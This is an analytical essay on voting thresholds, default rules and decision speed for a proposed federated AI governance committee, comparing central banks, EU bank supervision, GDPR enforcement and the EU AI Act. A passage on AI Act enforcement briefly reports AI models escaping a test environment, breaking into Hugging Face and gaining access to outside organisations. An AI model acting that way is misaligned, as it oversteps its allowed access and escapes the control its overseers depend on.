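The committee of the Montreal Protocol fund has seven donors and seven recipients. Rules published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, require it to try for consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group. When all 14 vote, any four members of one group can therefore block a decision, even if the other ten members, more than two-thirds, support it. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, this voting rule keeps either group from dominating the fund.

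A member can also have a veto simply because of its share of the votes. The IMF's biggest decisions need 85% of its weighted votes, and the United States holds about 16%, so it can block any of them alone.

### Passing and blocking in the model body

Suppose each of the 21 votes goes in favour of a measure with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that it passes is the sum of this expression over every number of votes k that is large enough:

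C(21, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(21 − k)

Here C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k supporters from 21 voters. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a less popular measure.

| Rule | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Chance of passing at 0.6 | Chance of passing at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 11 | 83% | 17% |
| Two-thirds | 14 | 8 | 35% | 1.2% |
| Unanimity | 21 | 1 | 0.002% | Almost zero |

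The 11 constituency votes, the same number that the smaller euro states share at the ECB, are enough for a simple majority but three short of two-thirds. The hosts have four votes and need seven more to block a simple majority, or four more to block a two-thirds majority. Together, the hosts and the six central members have ten votes, which is more than enough to block a two-thirds majority but one too few to block a simple majority.

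Host states might ask for a double majority instead, such as 11 votes overall and three of the four host votes. If each member independently had a 0.6 chance of voting yes, this rule would lower a measure's chance of passing from 83% to 44%. Any two host states could also block it.

The blocking minority changes slightly when all 38 states cast fractional votes, as they would on publishing a model's weights. Anything over seven votes then blocks a two-thirds decision, so 22 of the 33 non-host states could block one alone. The chance of passing at 0.6 would drop from 35% to about 22%, because with many small votes the yes share tends to be closer to its 60% average, which is below two-thirds.

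### Why more voters can help

Some questions, such as whether a developer's safeguards will hold, have a right answer. If each member has a 60% chance of being right about such a question, the 83% in the table is also the chance that a simple majority is right. A committee of five would be right 68% of the time, and a committee of 101 about 98% of the time.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result, his jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under those conditions, a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to choose the correct option by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

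Real committees don't meet the last condition. Secret ballots stop members from copying one another, but members who read the same test report will tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the resulting dilemma. Votes may be independent given the shared evidence, but sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then most voters are likely to be wrong. If a bad test left each member only 40% likely to be right, a simple majority of a 21-member committee would be right just 17% of the time, and adding members would lower that chance further.

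Shared evidence also changes the effect of a threshold. Suppose staff reports are reassuring half the time and worrying the other half, and each member favours release with probability 0.9 after a reassuring report and 0.3 after a worrying one. The average is still 0.6, but the chance of passing is now 51% under a simple majority and 50% under two-thirds, because the committee rarely ends up between 11 and 14 votes. Even under a unanimity rule, release passes about 5% of the time. Members who follow their governments' alliances would also not vote independently, but they would form two camps whose votes barely change whatever the report contains.

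Evidence from central banks gives little support for very large committees. Badinger and Nitsch cite an estimate that rate-setting committees of five to nine members have performed best, and suggest that members of larger ones find it harder to exchange ideas and have less reason to prepare. The theorem also does not help decide how much risk is acceptable, since members may disagree about that without anyone being mistaken.

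### The price of a higher threshold

With a higher threshold, a committee approves fewer dangerous models but refuses more safe ones. Suppose again that each member judges a model correctly 60% of the time, independently. Under a simple majority rule, the committee would approve 17% of dangerous models and refuse 17% of safe ones. Under a two-thirds rule, it would approve only 1.2% of dangerous models but refuse 65% of safe ones.

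Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If half of all applications were dangerous, two-thirds would be the better rule once a wrongful approval was about three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If one in ten were dangerous, a wrongful approval would have to be about 26 times as bad. A ratio of 26 is plausible for publishing a model's weights, which is permanent, but much harder to justify for a model that stays on the developer's own servers.

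In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of how a person would choose a group's voting rule, in a chapter available on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. As the required number of votes rises, the expected harm from decisions that others impose on that person falls, reaching zero at unanimity. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise, slowly at first and then steeply. The best rule is the number of votes that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

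Agreement becomes much harder to reach near unanimity because of bargaining. When a proposal needs 11 votes of 21, its supporters can replace a member who demands too much with another, but when it needs all 21, every member can hold out for concessions, and the most stubborn will do best.

Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should not use the same voting rule for every decision. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their established rights, and to accept smaller majorities for ordinary public business. Their example was a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours to change the permitted use of a plot.

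The argument depends on people not knowing in advance who will be outvoted, but the founders of an AI body would know. The United States can predict that most cases will concern its companies, so it has reason to want a high threshold for penalties, while a state with no AI industry can support a low one at little risk. The theory is still useful for sorting decisions, but it will not produce a number the founders agree on.

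### Why high thresholds protect old decisions

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf studied what happens when a central body can act only with the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments. His main cases were West Germany's federal system and the European Community's farm policy.

Scharpf pointed out that a voting rule's effect depends on what happens without agreement. When governments first negotiate a common policy, failure leaves each free to set its own, so they will sign only if all of them expect to gain. Once the policy exists, failure leaves it in place. Under unanimity, a single government that still likes the policy can then block reform, even as changing circumstances make it fit less and less well. European farm policy, for example, guaranteed high prices, which Germany had wanted for its farmers. It produced surpluses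 and rising subsidies, but by the time the costs became clear, the governments were stuck with it.

Member states may have given up the right to act alone. If so, nobody deals with a new problem when the central committee cannot agree on a response.

Governments can win consent by making concessions, but they have to give up a lot. Scharpf thought that the German federal government had often won the states' support through permanent concessions, and noted that the federal share of tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

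Compute thresholds, which go out of date quickly, are an obvious candidate for this trap. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, proposed a model of rate-setting committees that makes the problem precise. Members differ in the interest rate they want. They first decide by simple majority whether to go up or down, and then vote on one small step after another until a step fails to win a supermajority. If m is the middle member, and the rule requires k votes more than a simple majority, then:

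- if the old rate is below what member m − k wants, it rises to that member's preference;
- if it is above what member m + k wants, it falls to that member's preference;
- if it is anywhere in between, it stays where it is.

The same logic applies to compute thresholds. Suppose the model body's 21 members each want a different threshold, from 1 to 21 in units of 10^25 operations. Under simple majority, the committee settles on 11. A two-thirds majority requires three extra votes, so k is 3, and any existing threshold from 8 to 14 stays in place. A threshold of 3 would rise only to 8, the highest number that 14 members support. If the threshold is 11 and cheaper computing makes every member want a number three units higher, the threshold still stays at 11.

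The model assumes that members ignore how today's decision will affect the next meeting's starting point. A member who expected a number to stay in place for years would probably bargain harder over it.

### How well the model fits real committees

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia compared their consensus model with three others, in which the chair decides alone, the chair controls which proposals come to a vote, or the middle member's preference wins by simple majority. They tested the models on interest rate decisions by the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the ECB, the Swedish Riksbank and the Fed. The consensus model fitted best for all five, even though the British, Swedish and American committees formally decide by simple majority.

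A change in Israeli law provides a more direct test. Until 2010 the governor of the Bank of Israel set interest rates alone, and since then a committee has set them by simple majority. *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking* (Ruge-Murcia and Riboni, 2016) examined 257 decisions from 1995 to 2015. The rate stayed the same in 40% of decisions before the law changed and 72% afterwards. Rate changes also became smaller, with their standard deviation falling from 47 basis points to 14.

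Conditions differed between the two periods. Inflation was much more volatile in the first, and from March 2015 the interest rate was practically at zero. Leaving out the nine decisions after that date would reduce the 72% to about 67%. Stanley Fischer's record is stronger evidence, because he was governor under both systems and left before the rate reached zero. The rate stayed unchanged in 44% of decisions when Fischer decided alone and 62% when the committee decided. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni also simulated a single governor facing the later period's inflation and unemployment, and that governor changed the rate more often than the committee had. They did not claim that the committee's caution was good or bad for Israel.

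The 2010 model assumed a supermajority requirement, an assumption that Riboni and Ruge-Murcia themselves called ad hoc in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (2020). They replaced it with a chair who makes a proposal and a middle member who may get to make a counter-proposal. Estimated on FOMC meetings from 1974 to 2008, the new model gave results much like the old one's. The committee had always adopted the chair's proposal, but the estimates suggest that chairs designed their proposals to pass. Ruge-Murcia found the same pattern at the Bank of Canada in *How do central banks make decisions?* (2022).

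The evidence is most disputed for the ECB. Hayo and Méon object that the 2010 study assumed every member looked at the same euro area data, and did not enlarge the Governing Council when Greece joined. In their own comparison, weighted bargaining fitted best. Consensus missed the actual interest rate by an average of 1.33 percentage points if all members pursued national interests. If the Executive Board instead pursued the interests of the whole euro area, the average miss fell to 0.93, and consensus did nearly as well as bargaining. The consensus scenario with purely national interests best reproduced how slowly rates move, but predicted their level poorly.

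Simple majority rules seem to work like supermajority rules in practice, at least on committees whose members expect to keep meeting. Scharpf expected the same among small groups of governments, since each would rather give up some wins than risk some losses. If so, a two-thirds rule may work like a stricter one, and the founders should save it for decisions where they would accept near-paralysis.

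The required majority could also grow with the size of the change. Gersbach and Pachl's *Flexible Majority Rules for Central Banks* proposes this for interest rates, measuring the change over a given period and letting small changes pass with less than half the votes. An AI committee could let 11 votes raise a compute threshold by up to half in a year and require 14 for anything larger. Measuring the change over a period stops members from passing a large change as a series of small ones.

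### What happens if the committee cannot agree

The rules for releasing a model can use either of two defaults. Under "no release until approved", the developer waits until enough members vote in favour. Under "release unless stopped", the developer can release the model unless enough members vote against it.

Suppose a 21-member committee needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, to act, and 13 members want a model released while 8 do not. If release requires the committee's approval, the model stays off the market because its supporters are one vote short. If release is allowed unless the committee blocks it, the model goes out because its opponents have only 8 of the 14 votes they need. The default decides the outcome in the same way whenever 8 to 13 members favour release.

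The table shows the chance of release if each member favours it with probability 0.6.

| Votes needed to act | No release until approved | Release unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (simple majority) | 83% | 83% |
| 14 (two-thirds) | 35% | 99% |
| 21 (unanimity) | 0.002% | Almost 100% |

Under simple majority, the default makes no difference if all 21 members vote, because one side always has at least 11 votes. Under two-thirds, switching the default changes the chance of release by 64 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 11 to 14 under the first default changes it by 48. The default still matters more than the threshold when members share evidence. In the example where one staff report sways everyone, the chance of release was 51% with a threshold of 11 and 50% with a threshold of 14, but switching the default under two-thirds would raise it from 50% to 64%.

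Under world trade law before 1995, a ruling on a dispute took effect only if the member countries adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The World Trade Organization kept the consensus rule but reversed the default, so a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Members have never rejected a ruling this way.

Each default gives somebody a reason to stall. Opponents can block a release that needs approval by asking for more tests, while a developer whose release is automatic can get it through by answering questions slowly. The default should therefore guard against whichever mistake would be harder to undo, so the model body has a different rule for each kind of decision.

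| Decision | Majority | If the committee decides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and thresholds | Simple majority | The staff's proposed update takes effect |
| Appeals and new kinds of case on training runs and hosted models | Simple majority | The staff's decision stands |
| Publishing weights above the threshold | Two-thirds of all 21 votes | The weights stay private |
| Extending a pause after an incident | Simple majority | The pause ends |
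| Consequences of a breach | Two-thirds | No common penalty, but states may act alone |
| Sharing out benefits | Two-thirds, with a majority of both payers and recipients | Last year's shares continue |

The first row is meant to escape Scharpf's trap by preventing an outdated threshold from surviving through inaction. It also gives central staff considerable power, since a poor proposal becomes the rule unless 11 votes replace it. The row on breaches lets states act when the committee cannot, but a few of them might punish a rival over a finding that the others thought minor.

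The pause is the most debatable choice. A pause that continued by default would be safer, but it would let staff keep a company's product off the market as long as the committee was divided. Governments would probably respond by giving staff no power to pause anything.

The model body calculates the majority needed to publish a model's weights from all 21 members, so an absent member in effect votes no. If it counted only votes cast, 11 votes would be enough when five members stayed away. For a pause, it should count only votes cast, because otherwise a government could help end the pause by keeping its member at home.

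## Acting quickly: the record of other federated regulators

A default rule limits the damage when a committee misses a deadline, but sceptics expect a federated AI body to miss most of its deadlines. Other federated regulators have had to act under time pressure, and their decisions took anywhere from less than a day to more than four years.

### Central banks in March 2020

In the last week of February 2020, as the coronavirus spread beyond China, share prices fell faster than at any time since the 2008 financial crisis. The FOMC's next meeting was two and a half weeks away, but its members met by video on the evening of 2 March and voted unanimously to cut the interest rate by half a percentage point.

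The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. That week even US government bonds, normally among the easiest assets to sell, became hard to trade. On 12 March the New York Fed offered up to $1.5 trillion in short-term loans on the instructions of the chair, Jerome Powell, who had consulted the committee. On Sunday 15 March the FOMC cut the rate by one percentage point, almost to zero, and agreed to buy at least $700 billion of bonds. On 23 March it removed the limit on purchases.

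The regional members did not slow any of this. The Board had two empty seats, so five governors and five Reserve Bank presidents voted. The only dissent on 15 March came from Loretta Mester, the Cleveland president, who supported acting at once but wanted a rate cut half as large.

Part of the response did not go through the FOMC. US law gives the power over emergency lending to the Board in Washington, which normally needs five governors' votes and the Treasury secretary's approval. Only five governors were in office, so any one of them could have blocked the new lending programmes. This arrangement gave the decision to a small group but required near-unanimity within it, which worked because all five agreed.

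The ECB needed two attempts. At a scheduled meeting on 12 March, the Governing Council added €120 billion to its bond purchases. Its president, Christine Lagarde, then told journalists that closing the gaps between governments' borrowing costs was not the ECB's job, and Italy's borrowing costs jumped. Six days later the governors held an emergency call and announced a €750 billion bond-buying programme shortly before midnight. They also let purchases depart temporarily from each country's share of the ECB's capital, so the ECB could buy more Italian bonds than Italy's share would have allowed.

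Both committees had advantages that a new AI body would lack. They had bought bonds for years, so members mostly had to choose an amount, and they could stop or reverse the purchases later. The pandemic also hit every region at once. These cases show that a federated committee can act within days when its members want roughly the same thing, but they are weak evidence about what happens when members disagree.

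### Central banks in the euro crisis

The euro crisis is a better test of how quickly a divided committee can act. Greece admitted in October 2009 that its deficit was far larger than it had reported. The ECB began buying government bonds about seven months later, on 10 May 2010, hours after EU finance ministers agreed on a rescue fund. Axel Weber, the head of Germany's Bundesbank and a member of the Governing Council, publicly criticised the purchases the next day.

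By July 2012 investors were betting that Spain or Italy would leave the euro. On 26 July Mario Draghi promised in a speech that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency, before the Governing Council had agreed on any programme. The Council took six weeks to settle the terms on which it would buy a troubled country's bonds, and Jens Weidmann, Weber's successor at the Bundesbank, voted against them. The speech had already lowered borrowing costs, and the ECB has never used the programme. An AI committee could hardly achieve the same effect with a speech, because a chair's promise to act would not stop a dangerous model from spreading.

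The ECB took longest to announce large-scale asset purchases, which were meant to raise inflation to its target of just under 2%. Inflation fell below 1% in October 2013, but the Governing Council did not announce the purchases until 22 January 2015, 15 months later. The Fed had started buying Treasury bonds in March 2009.

Legal questions caused some of that delay. The EU treaties forbid the ECB to finance governments, and Germany's constitutional court had asked the EU Court of Justice to rule on the 2012 programme. An adviser to the EU court gave a broadly favourable opinion eight days before the Council acted. But the governors also disagreed about who would pay if a government defaulted. They compromised by sharing any losses on only 20% of the new purchases and leaving most of the rest with each country's central bank.

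The Governing Council was slow when a decision could move money or risk from one member state to another. Many of an AI committee's decisions would be like this, since penalizing a developer in one host state would help its rivals elsewhere.

### Bank supervision and silence as consent

Euro area leaders agreed in 2012 to put their largest banks under a single supervisor, and the ECB took on that role on 4 November 2014. This created a legal problem because the treaties make the Governing Council the ECB's highest decision-making body, but its members also set interest rates. They have little time to rule on individual banks and might let one job influence the other.

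EU governments solved it with a separate Supervisory Board. It has a chair, a vice-chair, up to four ECB representatives and one representative from each country's bank supervisor. A decision passes through it as follows:

1. Staff who supervise the bank write a draft.
2. The Supervisory Board approves the draft, usually by simple majority.
3. The draft goes to the Governing Council, which has at most ten working days to object, or 48 hours in an emergency.
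4. If the Council does not object, the decision takes effect.

The Governing Council can accept or reject a draft but cannot rewrite it, and it must explain any objection in writing. A national supervisor that disagrees with an objection can go to a mediation panel, which has one member from each country. There have been few objections, if any.

Treating silence as consent is safe here partly because every country has already had a vote on the Supervisory Board. If an AI body's central staff wrote drafts that took effect without any vote, a small state that missed an email could unknowingly agree to something important.

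The procedure alone could not handle roughly 2,000 decisions a year, so since 2017 ECB managers have made some routine ones themselves, such as approving many appointments to banks' boards.

Each of the 110 or so largest banks has a joint supervisory team made up of staff from the ECB and national supervisors. The team's coordinator works for the ECB and usually comes from a country other than the bank's own. Coordinators move to another bank after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the one they supervise. National staff speak the language, know the local law and have years of knowledge of the bank.

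The teams have a weakness that an AI body would share. The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that they relied heavily on staff chosen by national supervisors, and that the ECB had too little control over the teams' size and skills. A national supervisor that wanted to protect a bank could send few people or inexperienced ones. Still, an AI version would need only about ten teams, one for each frontier developer, and a coordinator from outside the host state would be harder for that state's government to influence.

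The system has been very fast in a crisis. On 6 June 2017 Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, ran out of cash as customers withdrew their deposits, and the ECB declared that it was failing or likely to fail. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which handles failed banks, sold the bank to Santander for one euro before it was due to open the next morning. A plan for such a sale also takes effect unless the European Commission or the EU's governments object within 24 hours.

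The sale wiped out Banco Popular's shareholders and was in practice irreversible. The Resolution Board relied on a hurried valuation that put the bank's worth between minus €8 billion and more than €1 billion. Investors sued, and five years later an EU court upheld the decision. Regulators can make irreversible decisions quickly, but they may have to do so on poor evidence.

### Data protection and the lead authority

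The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, has the opposite reputation. It lets a company operating across the EU deal mainly with one regulator, the lead authority in the country where the company has its main European base. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision, and the other national authorities concerned have four weeks to object. If none objects, they are legally considered to have agreed to the draft. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each country has a vote. The Board has one month to settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority and can take a second month in complex cases. If it still lacks that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.

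On paper this looks quick, and it contains both deadlines and silence as consent. The large cases were slow all the same.

| Irish case | Start | Draft decision | Final decision announced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, what it told users | December 2018 | December 2020 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Meta, legal basis for personalised advertising | May 2018 | October 2021 | January 2023 | 4 years 7 months |
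| Meta, sending data to the United States | August 2020 | July 2022 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| TikTok, children's data | September 2021 | September 2022 | September 2023 | 2 years |

In the first three cases, between 70% and 75% of the time had passed before the other authorities received a draft to object to. The later stages took half of the time only in the TikTok case. Most of the delay therefore arose while a single national regulator worked alone on the investigation, which, unlike every later step, had no time limit.

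Critics blamed Ireland. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose organisation noyb brought the advertising complaints, accused the Irish regulator of stalling and siding with Meta. In 2021 the European Parliament expressed concern that many cases referred to Ireland had not reached a draft decision. Ireland collects a lot of tax from the companies its regulator supervises, but the critics could not show that this had influenced any case.

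Defenders of the Irish regulator answered that it had an unusual number of the hardest cases, few staff at the start and a duty under Irish law to hear companies out at every stage. Companies also went to court. Facebook challenged the inquiry into data transfers, and an Irish court paused the inquiry for about eight months. National procedures differed too, so authorities could disagree about whether a complaint was admissible or what a complainant was allowed to see.

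Objections from other countries slowed enforcement but made it stricter than Ireland, the lead authority, would have chosen. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the dispute procedure the fine was €225 million. In the advertising case, the Board overruled Ireland on the main legal question. On an AI committee, a similar vote would correct a host state that was too lenient with its own developer, but the correction might come after the model was obsolete.

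Individual countries could act much sooner. On 30 March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a leak at ChatGPT. OpenAI had no base in the EU, so Italy had no lead authority to wait for. The company blocked Italian users and restored access four weeks later with clearer notices. Norway used the GDPR's emergency clause to ban Meta's personalised advertising on its own territory for three months from the summer of 2023. It announced the ban ten days after the EU's top court ruled against the company, but took another 15 weeks to obtain a decision from the European Data Protection Board that extended the ban across Europe.

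In late 2025 the EU adopted a new regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 12 months to produce a draft decision in simple cases and 15 months in others, with an extension of up to 12 months for complex ones. The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it has spent years on the case. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints are admissible and when each side has a right to be heard.

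With the full extension, the WhatsApp and data transfer cases would have met the deadline, and the advertising case would have missed it by more than a year. noyb argues that the regulation adds so many steps that it may slow cases down. Whether or not it does, a 27-month limit would be too long to be useful for a frontier model.

### The EU AI Act

EU lawmakers avoided a lead authority when they wrote the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises and coordinates but does not vote on individual models. A national authority that cannot get information it needs about a model may ask the AI Office, which has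 30 days to reply.

Lawmakers had reason to centralise because a handful of companies supply the same models to all 27 countries, and few governments could hire enough people able to test them. Experience with the GDPR had also shown the risk of making one small country responsible for the world's largest technology companies. The EU had already given the Commission the main responsibility for the largest online platforms in 2022.

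Member states still have some control over the rules and, as in bank supervision, their main power is to object before a deadline. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, explain that the Commission can change thresholds and benchmarks for models after consulting national experts. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where governments sit, objects within two months. The Commission's power to make such changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

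Novelli and colleagues would have preferred to keep some tasks inside the Commission and give others to an agency at arm's length from it. They also warn that a developer can contest the Commission's decision to classify its model as a systemic risk, and that a rich one could use the courts to postpone the stricter rules.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to change them and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

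The AI Office was still settling in when OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The office's unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

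The AI Office took its first formal step fairly quickly, sending requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026) and covered copyright as well as safety and security (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

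Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman then warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. It did so because it had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews.

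In late November the Commission was still sending both companies new questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

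Four months after the Hugging Face attack, the EU had announced no penalty or restriction. Member states have no vote on these cases, so disagreement between them cannot be the cause. A small staff and doubts about the law probably contributed. Both incidents began in testing, whereas the Act is mainly about models that companies put on the EU market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts questioning how far the Commission's powers reach. The campaigners see another obstacle in the strictest duties, which depend on what developers declare about themselves. A regulator that cannot check those declarations has to keep asking questions, even if few people need to agree on a decision.

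The national half of the system has been slower still. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for enforcement, according to 高. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponement also followed industry lobbying, so slow national authorities only partly explain it.

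The AI Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November, where members compared experiences and agreed to elect chairs for two-year terms. Uuk expects the next meeting in early March, about 15 weeks later. That interval is reasonable for an advisory body but would be far too long for one that had to approve models.

### How far AI moves during a delay

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, mostly on software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a delay of d months multiplies the length of task that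 the best models can do by:

2^(d/3.6)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. Three months is 0.83 of a doubling, a factor of about 1.8, and a year is 3.3 doublings, a factor of about 10. If the best model can do an eight-hour task when a case arrives, its successors will manage tasks of about 14 hours after three months and 80 hours, or two working weeks, after a year.

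The table applies this rate to the delays in the cases above, as if each body had been dealing with AI in late 2026.

| Case | Trigger | Decision | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Banco Popular | Out of cash, 6 June 2017 | 7 June | Under a day | None to speak of |
| FOMC's second cut | Pandemic declared, 11 March 2020 | 15 March | 4 days | 1.03 times |
| ECB pandemic purchases | Market reaction, 12 March 2020 | 18 March | 6 days | 1.04 times |
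| Italy's order on ChatGPT | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March | 10 days | 1.07 times |
| ECB terms for buying troubled countries' bonds | Draghi's speech, 26 July 2012 | 6 September | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Europe-wide ban on Meta's personalised advertising | Norway's ban, 14 July 2023 | 27 October | 15 weeks | 1.9 times |
| EU response to the Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | None by late November | Over 4 months | 2.2 times |
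| ECB large-scale purchases | Inflation below 1%, October 2013 | 22 January 2015 | 15 months | 18 times |

The Meta advertising case is missing because 55 months would give a factor of about 40,000, and nobody should extend a trend that far.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, such as allowing for people who failed a task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would put a year's growth between 8 and 13 times. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That would hardly affect the table, because an error that scales every horizon equally cancels out in the ratios between them.

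It is less clear what a longer horizon means outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's work with data that OpenAI and Google released about research tasks inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If AI performance on real work lags behind performance on tests like this, a committee's delay matters less than the formula suggests.

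The same proportional increase in time horizon can also mean different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress also depends on the kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

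Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger. Long software tasks include much harmless work, and a model could be dangerous because of one short skill, such as finding a flaw in a common program. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is therefore not necessarily ten times as harmful. The danger also depends on who can use the model and on its safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them.

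The model also does not improve while the committee deliberates. If it is unreleased, a slow review mainly means that the developer loses sales and the public goes without the model's benefits. If it is already on sale and misbehaving, people remain exposed to it during the review. In both cases, rival developers meanwhile catch up, last quarter's tests become too easy, and a refusal protects people for a shorter time. The formula is a rough guide to how quickly a committee's evidence goes out of date.

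### Comparison with a waiting period

Amodei's essay proposes "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

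The rest of the field advances by a factor of about 1.8 while a committee takes 90 days to decide. But if every developer observed a 90-day wait, the whole field would slow, because each model would start contributing to research later.

A waiting period may have only a modest effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested one in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it would be only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that pacing might gain a year or two. The result depends on one forecasting model's assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up research, but the reasoning behind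 it is sound.

For a federated committee, the wait is perhaps more useful as time for review. The body the committee would be modeled on meets about every six and a half weeks, so a 60-day wait would always include at least one scheduled meeting, and a 90-day wait would nearly always include two. A 14-day wait would usually include none, so the committee would have to vote by video or leave the case to staff. The wait would also cover models that a company uses only in-house, which a committee that approves releases would not see until later.

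Delays would matter to developers. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the committee reviewed only some of them, or reviewed some much faster than others, its schedule could determine which company was ahead.

### Features that went with speed

In the fast cases, Fed staff, ECB staff and joint supervisory teams wrote the proposals. In the slow GDPR cases, the regulator of the country where the company had its European base wrote them. An AI body should have a central team draft its decisions, because letting a host state investigate its own developers and draft the decision would copy the part of the GDPR that worked worst. The team should include host-state staff, who know the company and can get into its offices, but someone else should lead it.

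Deadlines need to cover drafting as well as review. The GDPR set deadlines for every stage except drafting, which took the longest. In bank supervision, the Governing Council has ten working days to object to a draft, but that limit would do little to speed decisions if staff could take three years to write it.

Delegation let committee members spend their time on the few decisions that needed them. The Fed's Board handled emergency lending, the New York Fed acted on the chair's instruction, and ECB managers took routine decisions. But the AI Office has nearly all the power over models in the EU and has still only asked questions, so delegation may achieve little without staff or a clear legal mandate.

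**Treating silence as consent** saved time in bank supervision but did not prevent delay under the GDPR. It speeds up only the last stage of a decision, and only if most members are content with the proposal. The model body already uses it for testing standards and thresholds, where the staff's proposal takes effect unless members vote to replace it.

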